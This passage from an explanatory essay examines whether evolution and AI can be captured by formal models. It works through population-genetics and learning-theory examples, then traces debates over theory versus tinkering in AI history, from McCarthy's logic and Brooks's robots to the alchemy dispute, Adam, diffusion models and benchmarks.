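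The replicator equation and Bayes' rule also share a limitation. If pᵢ is zero, then pᵢ′ is zero whatever the fitness, just as a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero under Bayes' rule. Before swim bladders evolved, the share of fish with them was zero, and the replicator equation would have kept it at zero. Biologists can add mutation to the model by giving each variant some probability of producing each of the others. A new variant can then appear in the population, but only if the modeller has already included it in the model's list of variants.

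Other results don't require such a list. In a population of N animals that each carry two copies of every gene, a new mutation begins as one copy among 2N. If it makes no difference to survival, each of the 2N copies is equally likely to be the ancestor of all the copies in the distant future, so the mutation has one chance in 2N of taking over the population. If such mutations occur at a rate of μ per copy per generation, 2Nμ new ones arise in each generation, and on average 2Nμ × 1/(2N) = μ of them eventually take over, whatever the size of the population. This result, central to Motoo Kimura's work in the 1960s, helps biologists use differences in DNA to estimate how long ago two species separated.

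J. B. S. Haldane had found a similar rule for helpful mutations in 1927. In a large population, a mutation that raises the average number of offspring by a small fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading. A mutation with a 1 per cent advantage therefore has about a 2 per cent chance, and otherwise dies out by accident while still rare. The same formula applies whether the mutation makes a tooth sharper or is the first step towards a swim bladder.

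Kauffman and Roli ask whether approximate theories of evolution might be possible, and reply that without a list of possible uses, no one can define probabilities or estimate errors. Haldane's formula is a counterexample. It allows only two outcomes, that a helpful mutation spreads or that it disappears, and gives a probability for each without specifying what the mutation is used for. But it can't predict which helpful mutations will arise.

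Kauffman has worked on a model of novelty that also leaves the novelties unnamed, but describes how fast possibilities multiply. *Biocosmology* (2022), which he wrote with three physicists, presents the "Theory of the Adjacent Possible" as a tool for modelling systems that create their own possibilities. In this theory, new kinds of thing arise from combinations of existing kinds. In a simplified version that counts only pairs, M kinds form M(M − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair has a small chance of yielding a new kind at each step. If that chance is one in a thousand, 100 kinds yield about 5 new ones per step, while 1,000 kinds yield about 500. The number of kinds therefore grows slowly for a long time and then very rapidly. Real biospheres may or may not behave this way.

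### Seeds that wait

Mathematical biologists have also modelled how lineages survive unpredictable conditions. Many desert plants live for one season, and some of their seeds stay dormant even after rain. In 1966 Dan Cohen explained this as what biologists now call bet-hedging, a strategy that lowers average success but also reduces variation in it.

Suppose that each germinated seed yields 4 seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, that a dormant seed has a 0.9 chance of surviving any year, and that good and bad years are equally likely. If a fraction g of the seeds germinates each year, the population multiplies by 4g + 0.9(1 − g) in a good year and by 0.9(1 − g) in a bad one. Growth compounds from year to year, so the long-run rate depends on the product of these two numbers rather than their sum. Over many years the population grows by a typical yearly factor of

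G = √( [4g + 0.9(1 − g)] × 0.9(1 − g) )

This is largest when g = 2.2/6.2, or about 35 per cent.

| Share of seeds that germinate | Good year | Bad year | Average of the two | Long-run yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 35 per cent | 2.00 | 0.58 | 1.29 | 1.08 |
| 70 per cent | 3.07 | 0.27 | 1.67 | 0.91 |
| All | 4.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |

A lineage that germinates all its seeds has the highest average growth, a factor of 2 per year, but it goes extinct in the first bad year. Its chance of lasting 20 years is about one in a million. The average is high only because the population would multiply about a trillion times in that rare case. Germinating 70 per cent of seeds leads to a slow decline, despite an average yearly growth factor of 1.67. If 35 per cent germinate, 1,000 seeds become about 4,500 after ten good years and ten bad ones, in whatever order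 the years come.

So the mathematics can express the difference between doing well on average and persisting, which is part of what Lehman and colleagues found missing from expected reward. It also covers some unforeseen events. A bad year in this model is any year in which the growing plants leave no seeds, so a drought and a beetle that arrived last month count the same, as long as bad years stay about as frequent as before.

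The model can't account for a fungus that rots dormant seeds, because it has no term for a year in which the soil is dangerous. The formula would still give 35 per cent as the best fraction while the seed bank died. A biologist could add a third kind of year, but would have to think of the fungus first.

### Evolution as a form of learning

Learning theory can help explain how a lineage might be prepared for situations it has not met. A learner succeeds if it answers new questions correctly after seeing only some examples. Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist who founded much of the mathematical theory of what machines can learn in a reasonable time, applied the same standard to evolution in *Evolvability* (2009). He called a biological rule evolvable if evolution can reach it with realistic numbers of generations and organisms.

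A cell might make an enzyme depending on which of 20 chemicals are present, which allows 2²⁰ mixtures, or about a million. In this example, the ideal rule is to make the enzyme only when chemicals 3, 7 and 12 are all present. Valiant scored a rule by how often it agrees with the ideal, minus how often it disagrees. If all mixtures are equally common, a genome that requires only 3 and 7 is wrong when both are present without 12, which happens one time in eight, so it scores 7/8 − 1/8 = 0.75. A mutation that adds chemical 12 to the rule raises the score to 1, while one that adds chemical 5 leaves it at 0.75. Selection can favor the first mutation, so the lineage can improve step by step. Valiant proved that evolution can find rules of this type efficiently. The finished rule is also right for mixtures that no ancestor encountered.

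Suppose the ideal is to make the enzyme when an odd number of chemicals 3, 7 and 12 are present. A rule of the same form that uses any other set of chemicals is right exactly half the time and scores zero, whether it has one chemical wrong or ten. Selection therefore cannot favor rules that are closer to the ideal, and Valiant's theory shows that evolution cannot reach such rules efficiently. Most verbal accounts of evolution do not provide a formal result about its limits, as this one does. But the model fixes the ideal rule and the list of 20 chemicals in advance, so no genome in it can respond if a twenty-first chemical enters the water.

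Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry extended the comparison in *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016). Biologists had long puzzled over evolvability in the usual sense, because natural selection cannot favour a trait for its future usefulness. Watson and Szathmáry pointed out that a learning program has no access to future examples either. It adjusts its connections to fit past examples, and it also does well on later ones that share their structure. They argued that selection can adjust the interactions between genes in a similar way. For instance, when selection repeatedly favours two traits together, it can strengthen the links that make them develop together.

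Kostas Kouvaris and colleagues tested the idea in simulations in *How Evolution Learns to Generalise* (2017). They evolved small networks of interacting genes that determined an organism's adult form. Selection switched from one target form to another, and the targets were built from shared groups of traits. Under random variation, some networks produced only the past targets, which they had memorised. Others also produced new combinations of the familiar groups that selection had never favoured. Adding noise to the targets reduced memorisation, as did penalising connections between genes, which favoured simpler networks. Engineers use both methods for the same purpose.

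These simulations show how past selection can prepare a lineage for the future, which helps explain the evolvability in Lehman and colleagues' account. They do not cover cases like the swim bladder, because the networks had a fixed set of traits and the new forms rearranged them. A lineage that had evolved to vary its legs and fins in useful ways would be ready for a future that favored a different arrangement of them.

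### Unpredictable and still formal

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, think that every algorithm has this limitation. They compare a program to a world of LEGO bricks. A builder can combine the bricks in endless ways, but their shapes and studs determine how they can connect. If the builder also has sticky tape and a cutter, no one can list all the possible parts or connections. They conclude that algorithms can neither evolve in truly new directions nor achieve general intelligence. In Avida, a simulated world of evolving programs, some programs have evolved into parasites on others. Roli and colleagues reply that this was possible only because the simulation had defined from the start what could serve as food.

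A much simpler program shows the difficulty with this argument. John Conway's Game of Life, published in 1970, takes place on an endless grid of squares, each either alive or dead. The only rules are that, at every step, a live square stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead square comes to life if exactly three are. Yet one pattern of five live squares, the glider, moves diagonally across the grid for as long as nothing gets in its way, though gliders appear nowhere in the rules. Enthusiasts later found patterns that produce streams of gliders, and used the streams as signals in patterns that work as computers.

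Because Conway's Game of Life can contain a general-purpose computer, Turing's theorem applies to it, and no general method can tell whether any given starting pattern will eventually die out. No one can list all the uses of a glider either, which can carry a signal, help to build another pattern or destroy one. Yet the game's complete formal description fits into two sentences, so a system can be formalised even if its future cannot be predicted in general and the uses of its objects cannot be listed.

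Kauffman and his co-authors anticipate some of this. Kauffman and Roli distinguish their claim from chaos, in which tiny errors grow quickly. If someone repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), an error of one part in a million roughly doubles at each step and ruins the forecast after about 20 steps. A forecaster can estimate how fast that error grows, but Kauffman and Roli hold that no one can do this for evolution. Roli and colleagues also grant that the behaviour of some programs can be discovered only by running them and is still "certainly algorithmic". So they do not rest their case on unpredictability. They would say that gliders were implicit in Conway's rules from the start, and that the biosphere has no such rules.

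The obvious candidate for those rules is physics. A detailed enough description of the universe might make all of evolution one path through a fixed, immense space, with hearts and swim bladders as patterns in it, like gliders in the Game of Life. Kauffman and Roli reply that in biology the whole explains the part, since a heart exists because animals with hearts survived. This is a good reason for biologists to talk about hearts as well as molecules, but it does not show that a description in terms of molecules is impossible. In the Game of Life, a square may be alive because a glider has just arrived, which also explains a part by a larger whole, but the rules still determine every square.

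Longo and colleagues add that some mutations begin with quantum events, which have no determining cause. But by their own account, quantum mechanics assigns probabilities to such events within a space fixed in advance. Their stronger reply is that this space would be the wrong one, because it contains no fins or lungs, and selection acts on organisms that float, breathe and hear. They thereby concede that a formal description might exist but deny that it would be useful to a biologist. Kauffman and Roli make a similar concession when they consider Pierre-Simon Laplace's imagined intellect, which knows every force and position in nature. They write that they are "clearly referring to human impossibility". *Biocosmology* similarly calls the lack of governing laws at least a "pragmatic impossibility" and attributes to "some" the view that no such laws exist even in principle.

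Jaeger, who worked with Roli and Kauffman on both evolution and AI, has since applied the argument to individual organisms. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) borrow the terms "small world" and "large world" from Savage, one of the founders of the theory of choice that Friedman defended. A small world contains only well-defined problems. An animal lives in a large world, where many signs are ambiguous, and it has to pick out what matters before it can reason about anything. Jaeger and colleagues claim that even bacteria pick out what matters, and that no algorithm can completely capture how they do it.

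Part of their case is the difference between a formal description and a formal mechanism. They object to treating a brain as a computer merely because a computer can simulate some of what it does. They are right that this doesn't follow, since a computer can also simulate a storm without anything getting wet. But this leaves open how good a simulation can be. A review also titled *Naturalizing relevance realization* objects that their argument relies on classical notions of computation and neglects unconventional ways of processing information.

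Roli and colleagues admit that researchers can always extend a formal model to include a behaviour it had left out, but they say that no number of extensions will make the model complete. They compare this to Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent and workable set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. A mathematician can add one of those statements as a new axiom, but the larger set will still leave others unproved.

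If they are right, every model leaves something out, but it doesn't follow that any one feature of life is left out of every model. Similarly, every finite list of whole numbers omits some number, yet every whole number appears on some list. A biologist writing before the swim bladder evolved would have had an incomplete model, but a biologist today can calculate a swim bladder's buoyancy from the volume of gas it holds, so the example does not show that swim bladders cannot be modeled mathematically.

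The weaker claim still matters to anyone who has to act on a model before learning what it leaves out, as the delivery robot's engineers do.

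## What the history of AI says about theory and practice

Engineers often have to build systems without a complete model of the world in which they will be used. Lehman and colleagues suggest that machine learning may already be relying less on formal problem statements, citing large language models as the example. Many inventions in the history of artificial intelligence worked before anyone could explain them, while several others began as mathematics.

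### Logic, neats and scruffies

The field of AI began with the conjecture that people could describe every aspect of intelligence exactly enough for a machine to imitate it. John McCarthy and three colleagues based their 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College on this conjecture. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) observes that the proposal never defined intelligence, because its practical purpose was to raise money.

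McCarthy spent much of his career trying to show that the conjecture held for common sense. In a 1959 paper he imagined a program that is given a few facts as logical statements: I am at my desk, the desk and my car are at home, one can walk around a home, and one can drive around a county. Given the user's goal of being at the airport, the program proves that walking to the car and then driving will get the user there. Logic is a formal mechanism here because the program reaches its plan by proof.

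Ten years later McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described what became known as the frame problem. Nothing in logic implies that walking to the car leaves the house where it was, so someone has to write that down. With 100 possible actions and 500 facts about the world, a program may need up to 50,000 statements about what does not change. Raymond Reiter showed in 1991 how to manage with about one rule per fact, each listing everything that can change that fact. This removed much of the bookkeeping, but each rule assumes that its list is complete. McCarthy knew that no one can write out every exception, such as a car that will not start because there is a potato in the exhaust pipe. He proposed a form of reasoning that assumes nothing is abnormal without evidence, but the programmer still has to decide what counts as abnormal.

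In the 1970s Roger Schank, whose group wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories, divided AI researchers into "neats" and "scruffies". Neats wanted a few clean principles, preferably in logic, while scruffies combined whatever rules and structures got a program to work. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, Minsky (1990) argued for combining approaches. Patrick Winston wrote in his introduction to the article that AI had no unifying theory comparable to Maxwell's equations in electromagnetism, and that it was time to build systems from diverse parts, each with its own justification.

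Neuroscientists still argue in these terms. The Agora Collective's *What is Fundamental Intelligence?* reports a debate in which Karl Friston took the neat side. He argued that one principle, reducing a mathematically defined kind of surprise, underlies perception, learning and action. Christopher Summerfield took the scruffy side and described intelligence as a set of practical solutions to particular features of the world, such as time running one way. The audience voted for Summerfield, but a better reason to doubt Friston's view is that he had conceded his principle makes no specific testable predictions on its own.

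### Robots without a map

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built robots with almost no explicit world models, an approach he set out in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) and *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). A conventional robot of the time used its sensors to build a model of the room, planned a path through the model, and then moved. If someone shifted a chair in the meantime, the plan was out of date. Brooks built his robots in layers that each connected sensing directly to movement. In his robot Allen, the lowest layer steered away from anything the sonar detected nearby, a second made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Each layer worked without the ones above it, so Allen kept avoiding chairs whatever else it was doing.

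Brooks drew part of his argument from evolution. Life took billions of years to produce animals that could move and survive in a changing world, and then a very short time to produce language and expert knowledge. He inferred that moving and surviving are the hard part. Jordanous (2020) describes Brooks's programme as an attempt to let the evolutionary development of human intelligence guide AI. In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), Brooks added that the design of conventional computers had steered researchers towards models of thought quite unlike biological intelligence.

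In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, a reply to Brooks, Kirsh (1991) granted that a creature can control "a startling amount of intelligent activity" without reasoning, by tuning its perception to what matters for the task. But he held that there is a limit to what it can do without concepts, and argued that perception, learning and control all need representations at some point. For example, a robot that reacts only to what its sensors detect now cannot go back for a parcel it left behind a closed door, because nothing inside it stands for the parcel. Another reply to Brooks, *Intelligence without Robots*, denied that studying agents in the real world requires robots. It recommended software environments such as operating systems and databases, where experiments are cheaper.

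Brooks's approach led to useful machines. iRobot, the company he co-founded, sold millions of Roomba vacuum cleaners, and the early models crossed a room using simple reactive behaviours and no map. Later models build maps so they can clean rooms they missed. Brooks's attempt to extend his methods to a humanoid robot in the 1990s did not come close to human abilities. This history supports both Brooks's starting point and the limit Kirsh described. It provides little evidence about evolution as a method, since engineers designed every layer.

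### From guarantees to deep networks

While roboticists argued over representation, machine learning researchers were choosing between methods with proofs and methods without them. By about 2000, many preferred the support vector machine, which separates two classes of examples by the widest possible margin. Its training problem is convex, so the error, plotted against the adjustable numbers, forms a single bowl, and a program that keeps moving downhill will reach the lowest error.

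Even tiny neural networks lack this property. One example is a network that multiplies its input by a number a, then by a number b, and is meant to return the input unchanged. Its squared error on an input of 1 is (ab − 1)². The error is zero at a = b = 1 and at a = b = −1, but it is 1 halfway between them, at a = b = 0. The error surface is therefore not a bowl, because a bowl doesn't rise between two of its lowest points. For networks with millions of adjustable numbers, no one could guarantee that training would not get stuck at a solution with high error.

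In 2012 a deep network, one with many layers, won the ImageNet contest for recognising objects in photographs. Its five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3 per cent of the images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Within a few years researchers in vision, speech and translation had largely moved to deep networks, although they still had no guarantee that training would succeed.

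Two accounts of the earlier neglect of neural networks give different causes. Yann LeCun, who worked on them throughout, blames the demand for proofs and says there was ample evidence at the time that the networks worked. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, write that support vector machines looked stronger on the benchmarks of the day, which were standard sets of test problems with a fixed way of scoring. The field overvalued theory if LeCun is right, but if Lotfi and colleagues are right, it followed its measurements, which favoured what worked with the small data sets and slow computers then available. Both could have contributed, but an episode with two such different explanations is poor evidence for either one.

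Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, drew a broader moral in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision had repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs. This helped for a while, but methods that made better use of growing computing power eventually overtook those programs. Sutton named search and learning as the two general methods that keep improving with more computation, and wanted researchers to give programs only the means of finding things out.

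Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that the successful vision networks were full of human design. A convolutional network slides one small filter over the whole picture because its designers know that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears. For a grey picture of 224 by 224 points, a three-by-three filter has 9 adjustable numbers, while a layer that linked every point separately to every output point would have about 2.5 billion. People also choose and label the training data. Brooks added that computing power was no longer growing as it had, and that human brains run on about 20 watts. His point about design still holds, though some researchers now have programs search for learning algorithms. Learned systems have since taken over much of what people once designed by hand, which supports Sutton's view.

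In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton argues against building human knowledge of domains such as chess or speech into AI systems, not against stating problems formally. The learning methods he favours start from an exact definition of reward.

### Rahimi, LeCun and the charge of alchemy

The quarrel over theory became public in December 2017, at the conference then called NIPS. Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht had won an award for a ten-year-old paper, and Rahimi used the acceptance speech to criticise the field. "Machine learning has become alchemy," he said (Synced, 2017). He meant that practitioners had many tricks that worked but little idea why they worked.

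LeCun, then at Facebook, answered in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*: "It's insulting, yes. But never mind that: It's wrong!" He argued that engineering has almost always come before theoretical understanding, citing the telescope, the steam engine, the airplane, radio and the computer. In his view, theorists study simple phenomena until something complicated becomes important in practice. He wrote that complaining that theory has not caught up "is like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz." He compared researchers who use only methods they can analyse to someone looking for lost car keys under a street light while knowing they are somewhere else.

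The steam engine is a good example. Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, and Sadi Carnot did not publish his theory of heat engines until 1824. Two of LeCun's other examples, radio and the computer, are weaker. Radio did precede information theory, as he says, but James Clerk Maxwell had predicted radio waves from his equations more than twenty years before Heinrich Hertz produced them. Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one.

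Even for steam, theory added something that trial and error could not. Carnot's work, in its later form, shows that no heat engine can turn more than 1 − T_cold/T_hot of its heat into work, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For an engine with steam at 373 K and a condenser at 293 K, the limit is about 21 per cent. An engineer who knows this would look for hotter steam to raise the limit instead of continuing to refine the valves.

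A few days after the speech, Rahimi and Recht clarified their position in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017). The rigour they wanted was chiefly better experiments, like the controlled ones physicists use to explain complicated systems. They complained that experiment in machine learning had come to mean beating benchmarks, and wrote, "The justification 'because it worked' is a justification of last resort." LeCun also wanted more understanding, so the two sides were closer than the word "alchemy" suggested. They differed mainly over how much a lack of understanding should worry people who are making progress.

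Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares alchemy to cryptography before Claude Shannon's theory of secrecy and Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman's work on public keys. Cryptography is a harder case for LeCun than the steam engine. A steam engine that has run for years will probably run tomorrow, but a cipher's past success is much weaker evidence that it will hold once a clever opponent starts looking for its weak point. Many people believed for some three centuries that the Vigenère cipher was unbreakable, until Charles Babbage and Friedrich Kasiski each found a way to break it.

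### Two tricks that outlived their explanations

Rahimi's speech used batch normalisation as an example. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced it in 2015, and it let them train an image classifier to the same accuracy as without it in one-fourteenth of the steps. During training, a network processes examples in batches. Batch normalisation takes each unit's values across a batch, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. If a unit produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for four examples, the average is 5 and the standard deviation about 2.24, so the values become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network then rescales and shifts them by amounts it learns.

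Ioffe and Szegedy explained the benefit of batch normalisation as a reduction in "internal covariate shift". As the early layers of a network change, the distribution of inputs to the later layers changes too, so the later layers have to keep adjusting. But they never specified how to measure the shift, as Lipton and Steinhardt complain in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, and other authors soon described the explanation as well known. In 2018 researchers tested it by adding random, shifting noise after the normalisation, which made the distributions less stable than before. The networks still trained about as well. The researchers found instead that batch normalisation makes the error change more smoothly as the network's numbers change, so each training step is more reliable. According to *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Rahimi had meant to add that batch normalisation works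 amazingly well in practice, but left the sentence out because of stage fright.

Adam is an even more widely used tool whose theory was wrong. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced it in 2014 as a rule for adjusting a network's numbers. Plain gradient descent moves each number downhill in proportion to the slope of the error. Adam keeps a running average m of recent slopes and a running average v of their squares, and moves each number by

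step = −α · m / √v

where α sets the overall step size. Dividing by √v lets numbers with small slopes move at a useful pace. Kingma and Ba included a proof that Adam converges on convex problems.

In 2018 Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar found an error in the proof and gave a simple problem on which Adam fails. Suppose a number x must stay between −1 and 1, and the slope is 3 on one step and −1 on each of the next two, in a repeating cycle. The slopes add up to 1 every three steps, so x should go down to −1. In a version of Adam where m is just the latest slope and v is 0.1 times its old value plus 0.9 times the latest slope squared, the large slope also makes v large, which shrinks the step taken on that slope. Once v settles into its cycle, x moves down by about 1.05α and then up by about 0.76α and 0.97α. It therefore rises by about 0.68α per cycle and ends up near 1, the worst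 possible value.

Reddi and colleagues proved that, for any fixed settings of the usual kind, there is a problem on which Adam fails to converge, and they offered a corrected algorithm. Most practitioners kept using Adam because their networks trained well. Later work showed that the original Adam can converge under certain conditions if its memory is long enough for the problem. The error in Adam's convergence proof therefore did little harm, since Adam's success depended little on the proof.

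### Inventions that began as mathematics

Reinforcement learning has the clearest case of theory leading. In the 1950s Richard Bellman worked out how to choose well over many steps. The value of a state s under the best policy satisfies

V(s) = max over actions a of { R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) }

where R is the expected reward, P the probability of reaching each next state s′, and γ the discount factor. The delivery robot's calculation, V = −1 + 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × V, was an instance of this equation without a discount. In 1989 Chris Watkins turned it into a learning method called Q-learning. The program guesses the value of each action, acts, and compares its guess with the reward it received plus its estimate of what follows. It then adjusts the guess to reduce the difference. Watkins and Peter Dayan later proved that this finds the best policy in a finite MDP if the program keeps trying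 every action in every state and reduces its adjustments suitably over time.

In 2013, a team at DeepMind combined Q-learning with a deep network and trained it to play Atari games from the screen. The proof that Q-learning converges does not cover this combination, which can become unstable, so the team needed practical tricks to stabilise it. But without Bellman's equation, the network would have had no target to train towards. The method also inherited the MDP's closed world, so this example of theory leading practice is also one that Lehman and colleagues criticise.

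Diffusion models, which generate pictures, came from physics. In 2015 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues borrowed an idea from the thermodynamics of systems out of equilibrium. They destroyed a picture gradually by adding a little noise at each step:

new value = √(1 − b) × old value + √b × noise

When b is 0.01, less than 1 per cent of the original signal remains after 1,000 steps. The theory shows that if each step is small enough, the reverse step has a simple mathematical form, so a network can learn to remove the noise one step at a time. The trained network then starts from pure noise and produces a new picture.

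Convincing pictures took another five years. The version that Jonathan Ho and colleagues published in 2020 used the U-Net, a network that, as Lotfi and colleagues recount, other researchers had designed to outline structures in medical images. Ho and colleagues also got better pictures by departing from the theory that had supplied the idea, dropping weights that the mathematical derivation had put in the training objective.

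A more recent case concerns hyperparameters, the settings people choose before training. One is the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the network. The best learning rate for a small network is usually too high for a large one, and trying several on a very large network is extremely expensive. Greg Yang and colleagues found a solution by studying networks with infinitely wide layers.

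In a simplified case, a unit adds up n inputs of about equal size. Before training, its weights are random, so positive and negative contributions mostly cancel and the sum grows like √n. The adjustments made in training tend to push the same way, so their combined effect grows like n. To keep the sum about the same size when n rises from 100 to 10,000, the initial weights should be 10 times smaller and the adjustments 100 times smaller. With the right scaling for each layer, the best learning rate hardly changes with width. Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million adjustable numbers, transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion, and beat the published results for a GPT-3 model of that size.

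*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) counts this as a success for theory but acknowledges that the theory does not fully explain it. The mathematics describes infinitely wide networks, while real networks have widths far smaller than the number of training examples. How well the settings transfer depends on how quickly their best values stabilize as width grows, which researchers are still working out.

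### Informal proofs and formal checkers

AI systems have come to find proofs largely by informal reasoning, even though mathematics might seem especially suited to formal mechanisms. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof worked in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. People first translated the problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad into Lean by hand. Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal, though some solutions took up to three days. A year later a version of DeepMind's Gemini model read that year's problems and wrote its proofs in English, reaching the gold-medal standard within the contest's four and a half hours.

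In July 2026 Nguyen wrote that AI systems solve research-level problems in mathematics, even though such systems had been known to claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Proof checkers matter because the systems' abilities are so uneven. A language model can write a long argument that reads well but has a gap on page 30. If the model or a mathematician translates the argument into Lean, the step with the gap will not compile.

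This division of labour provides a formal guarantee without requiring the model that finds the proof to reason in explicit logic, because the guarantee comes from the checker, which does. That guarantee covers only what the Lean statement asserts. In Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0, and Lean's standard library sets any number divided by zero equal to 0. A careless translation can therefore produce a statement that is easy to prove but differs from what the mathematician meant. Someone still has to read the statement and judge whether it expresses the right question.

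Mathematics partly supports both sides of the historical argument. Attempts to build general reasoners from logic alone did not get this far, which favours the scruffies. But the results are trustworthy because logicians worked out exactly what counts as a proof long before computers existed. Few other activities have such a definition; a delivery robot, for example, has no checker to determine whether it has dealt properly with a street market.

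### Whether deep learning is acquiring a theory

Simon and colleagues use the steam engine for the opposite purpose from LeCun, as a reason to expect a theory. Thermodynamics did come after the engines, but it explained far more than engines. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners still train networks by methods found largely through trial and error, and that theory plays little part in their daily work. But they think a "mechanics" of learning is emerging that predicts overall quantities in training, the way physics predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. Tomaso Poggio of MIT also compares the field with physics.

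One of their examples is the curvature of the error. Near the bottom of a valley, the error for a single number x is roughly ½sx², where s measures how sharply the valley curves. Its slope is sx, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηs)x. With η at 0.1 and s at 19, each step multiplies x by −0.9, and x swings from side to side as it shrinks. With s at 21, the factor is −1.1 and the swings grow. The boundary is s = 2/η, which is 20 here. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen, who co-wrote the paper, and others reported that the curvature typically rises during training until it reaches about 2/η, then hovers there, although a cautious engineer would stay well below that boundary. Theorists have since explained how the swings push the network towards flatter regions, and their predictions of its path closely match experiments.

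Older theory has also turned out to be more useful than it looked in 2012. A standard bound says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on new examples exceeds the error rate on n training examples by at most

√( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

where N is the number of different networks that training could produce. The 2012 ImageNet winner had about 60 million adjustable numbers and 1.2 million training images. If each number takes 32 bits, the bound allows a gap of about 23.5, or 2,350 percentage points, which is useless for something that cannot exceed 100. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) recommends bounds that replace ln N with ln(1/P), where P is the prior probability given to the particular network that training found. If simple networks get a higher prior and the trained network can be compressed to 100,000 bits, the gap is at most about 17 points.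 The size of the whole collection no longer matters. The price is that someone has to choose the prior before seeing the data, and the trained network has to be compressible.

Nguyen is more reserved. He accepts that some laws hold over an enormous range, such as the scaling laws relating a network's error to its size, data and training compute. But most predictions in deep learning apply only to closely related settings, and there is still no generally reliable way to tell when an input is out-of-distribution. Simon and colleagues agree that no one can yet predict the exponents of the scaling laws. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) adds that some puzzles theorists study do not arise in practical settings, and asks researchers to consider how an explanation would be useful.

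In their mechanics of learning, Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to rigorous bounds on the worst case. Even if it succeeded, such a theory would formally describe training but would not guarantee how a trained system behaves on a street it has never seen.

### What benchmarks leave out

Lehman and colleagues blame formal problem statements for the neglect of the unforeseen. Lotfi and colleagues similarly blame benchmarks for the neglect of ideas that do not yet score well. Lehman co-wrote both papers, so the second is not independent support for the first.

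Lotfi and colleagues trace the habit to the late 1980s, when DARPA (the American military research agency) and other funders grew tired of disputes over the nature of intelligence. The funders began to favour well-specified tasks with shared data and automatic scoring, so that anyone could see which method was ahead. This worked very well, and Lotfi and colleagues do not call it a mistake. They quote Recht's description of machine learning as "a massively parallel genetic algorithm" that pursues goals where steady improvement is possible and ignores the rest.

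They think this hinders exaptation, the reuse of old ideas in roles that no one planned. Their best example is backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how each number in a network affects the error. Its mathematical core appeared in 1970 in Seppo Linnainmaa's master's thesis, written in Finnish, about rounding errors. Paul Werbos applied the technique to neural networks in 1974 while trying to forecast politics, and it became popular in machine learning only in 1986. No benchmark for neural networks would have rewarded Linnainmaa's work. This history is also evidence against the view that theory is useless, since the idea that became popular 16 years later was a piece of mathematics.

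Benchmarks can also reward the wrong thing. Nguyen describes image classifiers that recognise cows much more reliably on grass than on a beach, because most of the cows in their training pictures were on grass. A test set drawn from similar pictures would not reveal this weakness. He also suggests that AI systems remain poor at learning continually over long periods partly because the field lacks good benchmarks for it. This is close to what Lehman and colleagues would predict.

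Lotfi and colleagues concede the obvious objection that no one can observe inventions that never happened, and that every neglected idea they cite eventually succeeded. They compare the situation to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will prove important. They also cite evidence that the range of topics in AI research has stopped widening, but they admit that the cost of computing and a shared recognition of what works may also explain this.

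Benchmarks and formal problem statements can also favor different methods. The ImageNet benchmark helped deep networks, which lacked formal guarantees, beat methods that had them. A field that judged papers only by their theorems would probably have taken longer to accept deep networks.

### What selected episodes can prove

Batch normalisation shows that a method can be useful before it has a correct explanation, and diffusion models show that theory can do more than explain methods afterwards. Single examples like these are enough to refute universal claims, but a list of famous inventions is a poor guide to which approach works better, because it omits the failures.

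Suppose that researchers try 10,000 tricks without a theory and 1 per cent succeed, while 500 attempts start from a theory and 4 per cent succeed. The attempts that start from theory are four times as likely to succeed, but historians would find 100 successes without a theory and only 20 with one, and might conclude that five-sixths of progress comes from tinkering. No one has the real figures, and they would be hard to collect because people rarely publish tricks that failed. A fair comparison would also have to account for effort, since an afternoon's experiment takes far less work than five years of mathematics.

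Attributing AI's successes to theory or practice is partly subjective. One historian could credit diffusion models to thermodynamics, and another could credit the U-Net and the decision to drop the loss weights that the theory prescribed.

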